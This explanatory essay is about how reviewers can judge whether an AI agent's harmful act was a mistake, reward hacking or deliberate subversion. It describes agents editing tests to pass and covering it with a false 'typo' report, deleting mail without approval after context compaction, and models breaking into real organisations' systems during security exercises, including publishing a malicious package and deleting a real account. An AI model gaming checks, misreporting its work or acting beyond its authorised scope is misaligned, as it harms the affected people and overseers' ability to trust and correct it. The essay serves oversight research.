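# What an AI agent's action record must contain for a reviewer to judge intent

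## What an agent's log shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Agents write software, handle customer requests and probe computer systems for weaknesses, and a single run can include a few actions or thousands. The software around an agent usually logs which commands ran and whether they succeeded. When a run goes wrong, a reviewer has to judge from that log whether the agent misunderstood something, took a shortcut to score well, or worked against its user on purpose, but the log is often consistent with all three explanations.

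A reviewer is anyone who reads the action record of a run and reaches a verdict. The reviewer can be a second language model, which researchers call a monitor. The action record is everything about the run that remains available to read later, whether in the log or outside it.

### How a run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a request. A program on the user's machine first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, tool definitions, the folders the agent may write to, the rules for when it must ask permission, the current folder, and the user's request. The program sends this prompt to the model, which writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then either requests a tool call or writes a closing message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, such as one to print a file, the program runs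 the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model reasons again after each result, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its closing message and control returns to the user.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the current prompt to work from. To tell whether an instruction was in the prompt when the agent broke it, a reviewer needs the prompt as it stood at that moment, which a list of commands does not include.

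### How compaction changes what the agent knows

A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window, and long runs exceed it. The program usually handles this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, normally written by the model itself, and the run continues from there. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a setting that keeps the last few turns word for word. It also suggests a custom summarising prompt when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

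Summaries are far more likely to lose prohibitions than requirements. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on tasks that required them to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet, and an original implementation. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still dropped 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a lost requirement by rereading its own files, but a prohibition often appears only in the prompt.

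Losing an instruction during compaction can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but do nothing until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that only asked it to continue, it deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. Restating the rule in the prompt reduced the number to 13. In those 13 sessions the agent had the rule and deleted mail anyway, so forgetting does not explain every deletion.

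Compaction is also a problem for the reviewer. In Codex, the newer form of compaction returns an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but is unreadable to the user. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related feature that clears old tool results and reasoning before the prompt reaches the model. With either feature, a stored history can contain every command and still differ from the context the agent worked from.

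### The layers of the record

The lowest layer consists of system events, such as commands, exit codes, file writes and network traffic. The operating system can capture these regardless of what the agent writes about itself, but they don't show why the agent acted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. At this level, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks just like a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a line to the file that lists a computer's scheduled jobs, an action that is "benign or malicious only relative to the request that prompted it".

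An agent's transcript is the ordered text of its run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, it typically includes the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the results. If an agent schedules a job that the computer runs an hour later, the transcript records the scheduling but not what the job did. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. Codex, for example, receives it as a readable summary plus an encrypted block.

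The third layer is configuration, which includes the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the permissions and the tools. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that these inputs are split among the makers of the test, the surrounding software and the model, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. They add that nobody can classify a run as reward hacking without the full set of instructions and constraints. The model's name may not be enough to identify which model ran, because a provider may change the model behind it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool that logs both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reported. The tool also saves the complete prompt before every call, so a reviewer can see what the model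 received even after compaction.

The fourth layer is the state of the environment, which includes what the files contained before and after the agent acted, which machines it could reach, and what its credentials gave it access to. This layer determines the limits actually in force, which can differ from those described in the configuration. Bolin notes that the permissions message in Codex covers only the built-in command-line tool, and that third-party tools must enforce their own limits. An agent could therefore read that it has no network access when it has a tool that can reach the network.

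The log ends with the final report, the agent's closing message to the user. It is useful because a reviewer can compare the agent's account of its work with what happened.

A record can be rich in all five layers and still lack the fact a reviewer needs to judge intent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that a message went out without showing which request authorised the recipient, and that a repository can preserve every edit without indicating why a shared file was within scope (the systems, people and methods that the agent had authority to touch or use). The paper argues against keeping everything, because rich logs expose private records and passwords to people who do not need them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for more detail about reasons, calling on developers to log the agent's reasoning, including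 the plans it rejected, along with inputs, tool calls and outcomes.

### One edit, three stories

Here is an invented case. A shop's programmer asks an agent to make the failing tests pass in the shop's payment software, without editing the tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. One test fails: it expects a refund of exactly $500 to need a manager's approval, and the software lets the refund through. After several hours of other work, the log ends like this:

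```
16:41:07  run tests                     exit 1   1 failed, 212 passed
16:43:52  read  docs/refunds.md         exit 0
16:44:30  read  tests/test_refunds.py   exit 0
16:47:15  write tests/test_refunds.py   exit 0   1 line changed
16:47:41  run tests                     exit 0   213 passed
```

An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, and 0 means it ran without error. The code doesn't show whether the agent had permission to run the command.

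In the first story, the agent's edit to the test is a mistake. The program compacted the run at about three o'clock, and the summary kept the instruction to make the tests pass but lost the ban on editing them. The agent read in the shop's documentation that refunds "over $500" need approval, concluded that the test had the boundary wrong, and corrected the test. If the ban had still been in its prompt, it would have stopped and asked.

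In the second story, the agent could see the ban throughout. It realized that a proper repair would take a lot of work, and it changed the expected answer because success meant passing every test. This was reward hacking, and the agent did not intend to harm the shop.

The third story is deliberate subversion. The agent knew about the ban and knew the test was right. It wanted $500 refunds to go through without approval, and the test would have exposed the gap. It changed the line and told the programmer it had corrected a typo.

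The log is the same in all three stories. They differ in what the prompt contained at 16:47, in what the agent was trying to bring about, and perhaps in the closing message. A saved copy of the summary would be some help. If it omits the ban, that supports the first story, but only if the edit came after the compaction. In the runs that Salle and colleagues studied, reward hacking began before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction could not have started it. They suggest that the hacking may instead cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include that rule in its summary.

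Researchers have built real versions of this situation. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the task description, for example by changing a correct expected value of 4 to 5. An agent can then pass only by taking a shortcut. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses these tasks and applies mechanical rules to determine whether an agent tampered with the test file or tailored its code to the faulty test. The rules establish what the agent did, and the paper calls the cases they catch potential reward hacking. It also lists the ways a misbehaving agent can account for its act: it can declare the act honestly, make a claim that the act's effects refute, or give a plausible reason. The "typing error" in the third story and the honest misreading in the first are both plausible reasons.

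In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) uses the saved environment to detect score manipulation in three scripted runs. In each run, an agent had to reconcile six orders with delivery records, and it earned a perfect visible score with only half the orders right. The first run had recorded all six, with errors in three. The second had done three but marked all six complete. The third had done three and removed the others from the list that determined the score. Kezendirane then undid the suspect step in the final state and scored again. The run with the errors kept its 1.0, and the other two fell to 0.5. This separates manipulating a score from failing to earn it, which comparing the original scores could not do. But the resulting labels describe behaviour, and Kezendirane concedes that they "cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion".

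### The three verdicts and the ground between them

A mistake is a harmful or wrong act that the agent would not have taken if it had understood the facts or the instructions. Reward hacking is meeting the measure of success in a way the task-setter did not want. Deliberate subversion is knowingly working against the people the agent serves, usually while hiding it.

The same action can fit more than one of these definitions because they use different criteria. Mistake depends on what the agent would have done with better information, while reward hacking depends on how the agent got its result and what whoever set the task wanted. Subversion depends on what the agent knew and what it was trying to do, and formal accounts of intent differ over how to establish either. For example, an agent that edits a test, sincerely believing that the user only wants a clean result, has both made a mistake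 and hacked the reward.

Two other kinds of conduct fit none of the three well. Recklessness is going ahead despite signs of serious harm, without aiming at the harm. For example, the agent might read a comment on the refund test, "required by the auditors", and edit the line anyway to finish the job. It has the relevant fact, so it can't be excused as mistaken, but it has no wish to defraud anyone. Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively, in a way that favours continuing the task. Here the agent might rely on "over $500" in the documentation and dismiss as outdated three other pages that give the threshold as "$500 or more". Its false belief about the test looks like a mistake, but it reached that belief by discounting the evidence against continuing. A mistake, as defined above, is something that better information would have prevented, and here one more page might have made no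 difference.

In 2026, Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### What depends on the verdict

If the edit was a mistake, the first fix should be to the instruction or to how the software carries it through a long run. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found loss of control in 0% of runs when summaries kept the limits on an agent's authority and in 87% when summaries left them out. Wording also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false. Some mistakes require training the model. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions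 less well on long runs and trained one of them to do better (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

Reward hacking suggests a problem in training, where the model may have learned that such shortcuts earn reward. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

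If the agent deliberately subverted its instructions, better wording will not help, and the developer has to consider withdrawing the model. Developers also withdraw models for less than deliberate subversion. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions, and restored limited access after retraining it and adding monitoring. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within authorised scope and at reporting its own actions.

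A wrong verdict does harm in either direction. If the programmer takes subversion for a mistake, the shop writes a clearer instruction but keeps the same agent. The opposite error leads a developer to shelve a sound model, and the next one loses the same rule at its next compaction. Reviewers who cannot tell which happened have to assume one or the other. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public reports for signs of AI systems working against their users, instructs its classifier to assume mundane error when in doubt. The paper notes that a coding agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing a different objective, or may have misunderstood or forgotten what the user wanted. According to the paper, the innocent explanation will probably become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models grow more capable.

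## What intent means and which facts would establish it

The three explanations of the refund edit differ in what the agent knew and what it was trying to achieve. Criminal courts have long had to decide what people knew and intended, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define knowledge and intent precisely.

### Grades of fault in criminal law

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, sorts fault into four grades. It influenced the fault provisions of twenty-five US states, according to England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). The Code covers people and companies, so no court could convict an AI agent under it, but each grade depends on a particular fact that a reviewer can look for in a record. The table applies the grades to $500 refunds going out without a manager's approval, one harm that could follow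 from the edited test.

| Grade | What the Code requires | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The agent edited the test so that the refunds would go out |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The agent only wanted the tests to pass, but knew the refunds would go out |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent noticed signs that the test was right and edited it anyway |
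| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | The agent never noticed the signs, though a careful programmer would have |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from the conduct expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. An agent that opened a file containing a warning may have missed the warning, so to establish recklessness the reviewer also needs some sign that the agent took it in, such as a mention in its written reasoning.

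Courts assess state of mind separately for each element of an offence. In all three stories the agent changed the file on purpose. A reviewer must still judge whether it knew about the ban and whether it wanted the refunds to go out, and needs separate evidence for each.

Under the Code, a mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest but careless mistake defeats a charge that requires knowledge, but not one that requires only negligence. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. This covers people who avoid finding out. It also helps with biased reasoning, such as that of the agent that dismissed the pages contradicting its view of the refund rule. If the agent still thought the test was very probably right, then under the Code it knew the test was right.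 If it had come to believe the test was wrong, it did not know, though it may have been reckless or negligent in forming that belief.

Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but the Code makes an exception for a law that nobody had published or reasonably made available. An agent is in much the same position when a summary drops a ban from its prompt.

### Intention as commitment to a plan

Purpose is the hardest grade of intent to establish because it concerns the agent's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and doing it with a further intention. A reviewer mostly needs to know about further intentions, such as what the agent was trying to achieve by editing a test.

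*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that intentions are a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. People plan in advance, and their intentions are typically parts of those plans. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that they can't do both, but they can't rationally intend both, because a plan should be one that the person could carry out if their beliefs are true. In Bratman's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an intention controls conduct, tends to persist without reconsideration, and guides further reasoning about means. Plans start out partial, and people fill them in as circumstances change.

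If this is right, an agent committed to a plan should leave evidence of it at several points in a run. An agent that planned to let the refunds through might have looked up which tests covered approvals, tried again after a first edit failed, or rejected a repair that would have closed the gap. A single edit with nothing leading up to it is weaker evidence of a plan.

The edit to the test could still be intentional even if the agent had no plan to make it. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, when he knows the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If he hits one through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he cannot rationally have intended to hit each of them, since he knew he could not hit both. So a person can do something intentionally while intending only to try.

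Bratman also separates what people intend from what they merely expect. Information Philosopher's web page on the ethics of foreseen harm, *Double Effect*, reproduces his best-known example. Terror Bomber bombs a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children there. Only Terror Bomber needs the children's deaths for his plan to work.

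The same distinction separates the subverting agent from a reward-hacking agent that realises what its edit will do. Either could write in its reasoning that "this will let $500 refunds through". That sentence would establish that the agent knew the effect of its edit, but not whether the effect was its purpose.

### The counterfactual test

One way to distinguish a goal from a side effect is to ask whether the agent would have chosen differently had its act not produced the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this question into a formal definition. They assume an agent that chooses the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. In its simplest form, the agent intended to affect an outcome O by doing a if there is some alternative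 act a′ for which

```
E[ u(a) ]  ≤  E[ u(a′, O ← o_a) ]
```

Here u is the value the agent places on how things turn out, and E averages over everything it considers possible. O ← o_a means that the outcome is held at whatever value a would have given it, even though the agent does a′. If the inequality holds, the agent had no reason to prefer a once that outcome was guaranteed, so its reason for doing a was to affect the outcome.

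Suppose a reward-hacking agent values passing tests at 10, the refunds at 0, and the edit itself at −1. Editing the test is worth 9 to it, and leaving the test alone is worth 0. If the tests were going to pass anyway, leaving the test alone would be worth 10 and the agent would not edit, so it intended the tests to pass. If the refunds were going out anyway, leaving the test alone would still be worth 0 and the agent would still edit, so it did not intend the refunds. An agent that valued the refunds at 10 and passing tests at 0 would have intended the refunds but not the passing tests.

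The full definition is more complicated, partly because an agent can have two motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, though either death alone would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple definition implies that he intended neither death. They solve this by holding several outcomes fixed together and looking for the smallest set that removes his reason to act. A reviewer who checks motives one at a time could make the same error and clear an agent that edited the test both to pass it and to let the refunds through.

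What someone intends also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In another of their examples, someone chooses between two jobs that pay the same $1,000 and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. Likewise, the reward-hacking agent edited the test to make it pass if the alternative was doing nothing, but to save work if the alternative was repairing the software, which would also have made the test pass. A reviewer can see the intent to save work only by including the repair among the alternatives.

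*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result. In one example, a recommendation program shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program but one it cannot cause. Under the original definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold fixed particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and they prove that under their version an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

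Their definition covers steps towards a goal as well as the goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on. Likewise, if the subverting agent lied about a typing error to keep the programmer from restoring the test, it intended the deception. But the definition leaves out side effects the agent foresaw. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car, though under the Model Penal Code he would have destroyed it knowingly. A reviewer who applies only the counterfactual test will therefore miss knowing and reckless harm.

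Both papers make intention depend on what the agent believed. They use an old example from philosophy in which a man sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He has the motive and causes the death, but he does not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. A suspicious remark early in a transcript, followed by a harmful act, could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so the reviewer also has to show that the agent understood what the act would do.

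Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess blame differently from intent. They discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug he honestly believes is safe, but who was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had, which is close to how the Code treats negligence.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

These definitions require the agent's beliefs and values, and an action record contains neither. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version: fix the outcome in the environment itself and see whether the agent acts differently. They write this as

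```
Γ(M)  ≠  Γ(M_O)
```

where Γ(M) is what the agent does in environment M, and M_O is the same environment with the outcome already secured. They prove that this version agrees with the definition based on beliefs and values if the agent always makes the best choice under such changes and departs from its alternative only for a real gain. Language models satisfy these conditions approximately at best.

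Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was aimed at getting help. In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

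The test can go wrong when the added sentence changes more than the outcome it was supposed to hold fixed. In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

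Two changes would distinguish the three explanations for the refund edit. First, the programmer could agree to accept the work with the refund test still failing. The mistaken agent and the reward-hacking agent would then have little reason to edit the test, while the subverting agent would still want it gone. Second, the programmer could repeat the ban just before the edit. The mistaken agent would stop and ask, while the other two, which already knew about the ban, would probably go ahead.

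The repeated ban has the same weakness as the sentence about the explosive. It is more prominent than the original, so an agent that had been ignoring the rule might obey the reminder and look as though it had forgotten the rule. Running either version also requires restarting the agent from a saved point, a method called resampling, which a reviewer cannot do with only a list of commands.

### How much a record entry is worth

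A reviewer who cannot rerun the agent has to weigh the entries that exist. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after the reviewer sees an entry e:

```
P(H | e)  =  P(e | H) × P(H)  /  Σ P(e | H′) × P(H′)
```

P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the entry is considered, and P(e | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the entry if that explanation were true. The sum runs over all the explanations under consideration. If the entry is equally likely under every explanation, the likelihoods cancel and the probabilities don't change, so the entry doesn't help a reviewer choose between the explanations.

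Suppose that before opening the record, a reviewer assigns a probability of 80% to mistake, 18% to reward hacking and 2% to subversion. These figures and the likelihoods below are illustrative.

| Evidence, added in order | Likelihoods | Mistake | Reward hacking | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| The edit returned exit code 0 | equal | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| The agent had read the ban | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 53% | 42% | 5% |
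| The final report does not mention the edit | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The exit code doesn't change the probabilities, because the command would have succeeded under all three explanations. The next piece of evidence, a saved prompt, proves that the agent had read the ban and still had it in context when it made the edit. A mistake is now less likely but still possible, because the agent might have thought the ban didn't cover correcting an obvious error. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.16, 0.126 and 0.014, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by that total gives 53%, 42% and 5%.

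The saved prompt doesn't help the reviewer distinguish reward hacking from subversion, because the ban has a likelihood of 0.7 under both explanations. Hacking remains nine times as probable as subversion, as it was before the reviewer saw the prompt. The silent report reduces the ratio to six to one. To raise the probability of subversion to 50%, the reviewer would need another entry about ten times as probable under subversion as under the other two explanations.

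The starting probabilities also affect the result. A reviewer who began at 60%, 30% and 10% would end at 16%, 56% and 28% on the same evidence. Both reviewers would then consider hacking most likely, but they might disagree about whether to keep the agent running.

The reviewer could also count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the likelihoods for a report that omits the edit have to describe agents that had already read the ban. If the agent's reasoning included a decision not to mention the edit, the omission would add almost no evidence, because the reviewer would already expect it.

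### Whether a model can intend anything

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, questions whether anyone should draw such conclusions from transcripts at all. It examines research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not want it to have, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

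Part of their objection is that models may not have intentions. A prompt can make a model play many different characters, so it may have no single identity that could hold an intention. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance is little evidence of what the actor wants, and does not predict what he will do offstage. They accept that it may be reasonable to take a functionalist stance and attribute an intention to a system when its behaviour suggests one, but they argue that many studies use mental language their findings do not support.

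The behavioural definition answers this part of the objection well. A developer deciding whether to reword an instruction or withdraw a model needs to know what the model would do under other conditions, and can find out without settling whether it has a mind. If an agent edited the test because its prompt had cast it as a programmer who cuts corners, changing the prompt should stop the behaviour. The developer still has a problem if the agent edits tests under every prompt, even if it was playing a role each time.

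This notion of intent is very broad. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can apply to any system that adapts when an outcome is guaranteed, such as a thermostat that turns off the heating in a warm room. They consider the word more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A reviewer who finds intent in this sense can use it to predict the system's behaviour, but the finding does not imply that the system has experiences or is morally guilty.

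The behavioural definition does not answer the other part of the objection, that people read too much into striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues discuss the widely repeated story that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, and the prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received. They also discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

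Another of their cases resembles the silent final report. A model playing an assistant at an electric-car company wrote positive comments about the company on request. When it was later told of an audit and asked to report any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have thought the request was unethical. They argue that deception requires an agent to hold an accurate view privately while giving someone else a false one, and that silence alone does not establish the private view. They treat written reasoning as suggestive evidence of that view, but warn that the reasoning may reflect only part of the process behind an answer.

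The calculation for the refund edit has the same weakness. It used a 30% chance that an honestly mistaken agent would leave the edit out of its report, and only a comparison with ordinary runs could justify that figure. If the chance were 60%, the final probabilities would be 52%, 41% and 7%, and mistake would still be the most likely explanation.

Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and one call is not enough to tell which. Over many matches, honest errors should sometimes favour the opponent, while a cheat's errors would mostly favour the cheat.

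## Four intrusions during security tests, as their transcripts read

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge what its models had known and intended when they broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts. It published a first account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A longer account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident and changed the company's judgement.

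All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The prompt describes a fictional scenario and names a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve hidden information called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Each prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and a misconfiguration left a route to the internet open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

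Claude's task in the exercises was to attack a computer, so an attack in the log is not a sign of bad intent. A reviewer has to work out what Claude thought it was attacking and whether it thought it had permission. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the logs were long.

### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. By action 30 it had found credentials inside the exercise that let it reach the real internet. It also found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

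The model spent most of the run getting an account on the registry. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number to register with, and at one point looked for money to buy one. Around action 1,400 it published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

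These actions show great persistence in pursuit of the flag. Anthropic thinks publishing the package may have been the solution the exercise's designers intended. But the model would have taken the same steps in a perfect replica of the internet, so a reviewer can't tell from the actions alone whether it thought the registry was real.

The model considered this question in its written reasoning. At action 81 it noted that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it did so because it did not recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems it reached gave the year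 as 2026. A model's training data end some time before people use it, so a correct date can look like one in the future.

After that, the model assumed that the scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise. By Anthropic's count, its reasoning treated incoming evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, ignored the question of whether the system was real in 27%, and clearly labelled the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1%. In five places, it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so they are weak evidence that the model didn't care whether the system was real.

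The passage at action 82 is much stronger evidence. It shows that the model understood what it would be doing if the internet were real, but not that its conclusion was insincere. Anthropic also calls the model's assessment negligent, because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

Someone reading this transcript sees the same false sentence about internet access that the model saw, and needs outside evidence to know it was false. Some of that evidence is public for this run. An outsider called Boyd identified the package, and the journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite*, checked the claim against the registry's change log. A user created the package on 18 July 2026, and the registry quarantined it within 18 minutes. Download statistics show that Python's standard installer downloaded it 19 times that day.

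The company's July account had not dated the run, so the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of incidents involving AI, used the date of disclosure instead. Anthropic had also misstated how long the package was available. In September it first said about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. The registry's date also shows that the year 2026, which Mythos 5 took as a sign of staging, was correct.

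### The research model that tested its surroundings

The second model, which Anthropic used internally for research and has not named, was about as capable as Mythos 5. It attacked its assigned target through a gateway for roughly 470 actions before the target stopped responding. The model then searched for the target and ended up on the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated whether this internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) and running tests as it went. One security certificate exactly matched the genuine published one, but a well-known public storage folder was missing, and some replies came back faster than the model thought a real connection allowed. It counted 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. At action 627 it proposed that the whole exercise might be running in "a FUTURE-DATED,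 HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA", and adopted that theory.

The model then scanned the machines around its old target (roughly 9,000, according to Anthropic's July account) and decided that the live ones were targets for other competitors, when they actually belonged to unrelated organisations. It tried to break into several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

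The actions in this run are better evidence of what the model believed than the actions in the Mythos 5 run. The model spent time testing whether the internet was real, which brought it no closer to the flag, so the answer seems to have mattered to it. Its decision to stop also suggests this. But the model had already spent more than a hundred actions working through the company's applications, and had come across the name, before it drew the conclusion. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

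The written reasoning explains the attack by showing that the model took its victims for other people's practice targets, which a list of connections would not reveal. It also records the model's decision that the company was out of scope. No prompt had set that limit, and the model could have applied it hundreds of actions earlier.

The transcript doesn't show that the exercise software automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model could not tell whether the target had crashed, moved, or gone silent as part of the puzzle. A reviewer who knows about the time limit can see that the task had become impossible and that the model had no command for ending it. This makes the continued search easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse breaking into a machine whose owner the model had only guessed at.

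### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs it mistook the same real company for the fictional one. Anthropic looked most closely at the run with the most aggressive actions. In that run, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name, then searched for anything else the company might own. It found a real business with a nearly identical name, broke into its web application, downloaded user records and deleted an account. It stopped when the application's server no longer responded.

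This model did not think it was in a simulation. At action 1,820 it remarked that it had reached a real website, and at action 1,863 it counted 433 users and called them real. According to Anthropic's July account, the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

The model's mistake, if it made one, was about whether it had permission. In its reasoning, it repeatedly treated the company as part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. Its behaviour fits this assumption quite well. It searched the company's user list for the flag, which would make little sense if it thought the company was unrelated to the exercise. At action 2,070 it was still wondering whether the organisers had added one of the users as the answer. But it barely tried to check, and it was deleting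 a real person's account based on a shared name. Anthropic considers this reckless, though less worrying than the conduct of Mythos 5.

A reviewer cannot tell from the transcript whether permission existed, and has to ask Irregular, which had chosen the fictional name, or the company. The model also found accounts in the company's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. A reviewer who read only one transcript could take these accounts as proof that the organisers had prepared the site. The model could have taken them the same way, which counts slightly in its favour.

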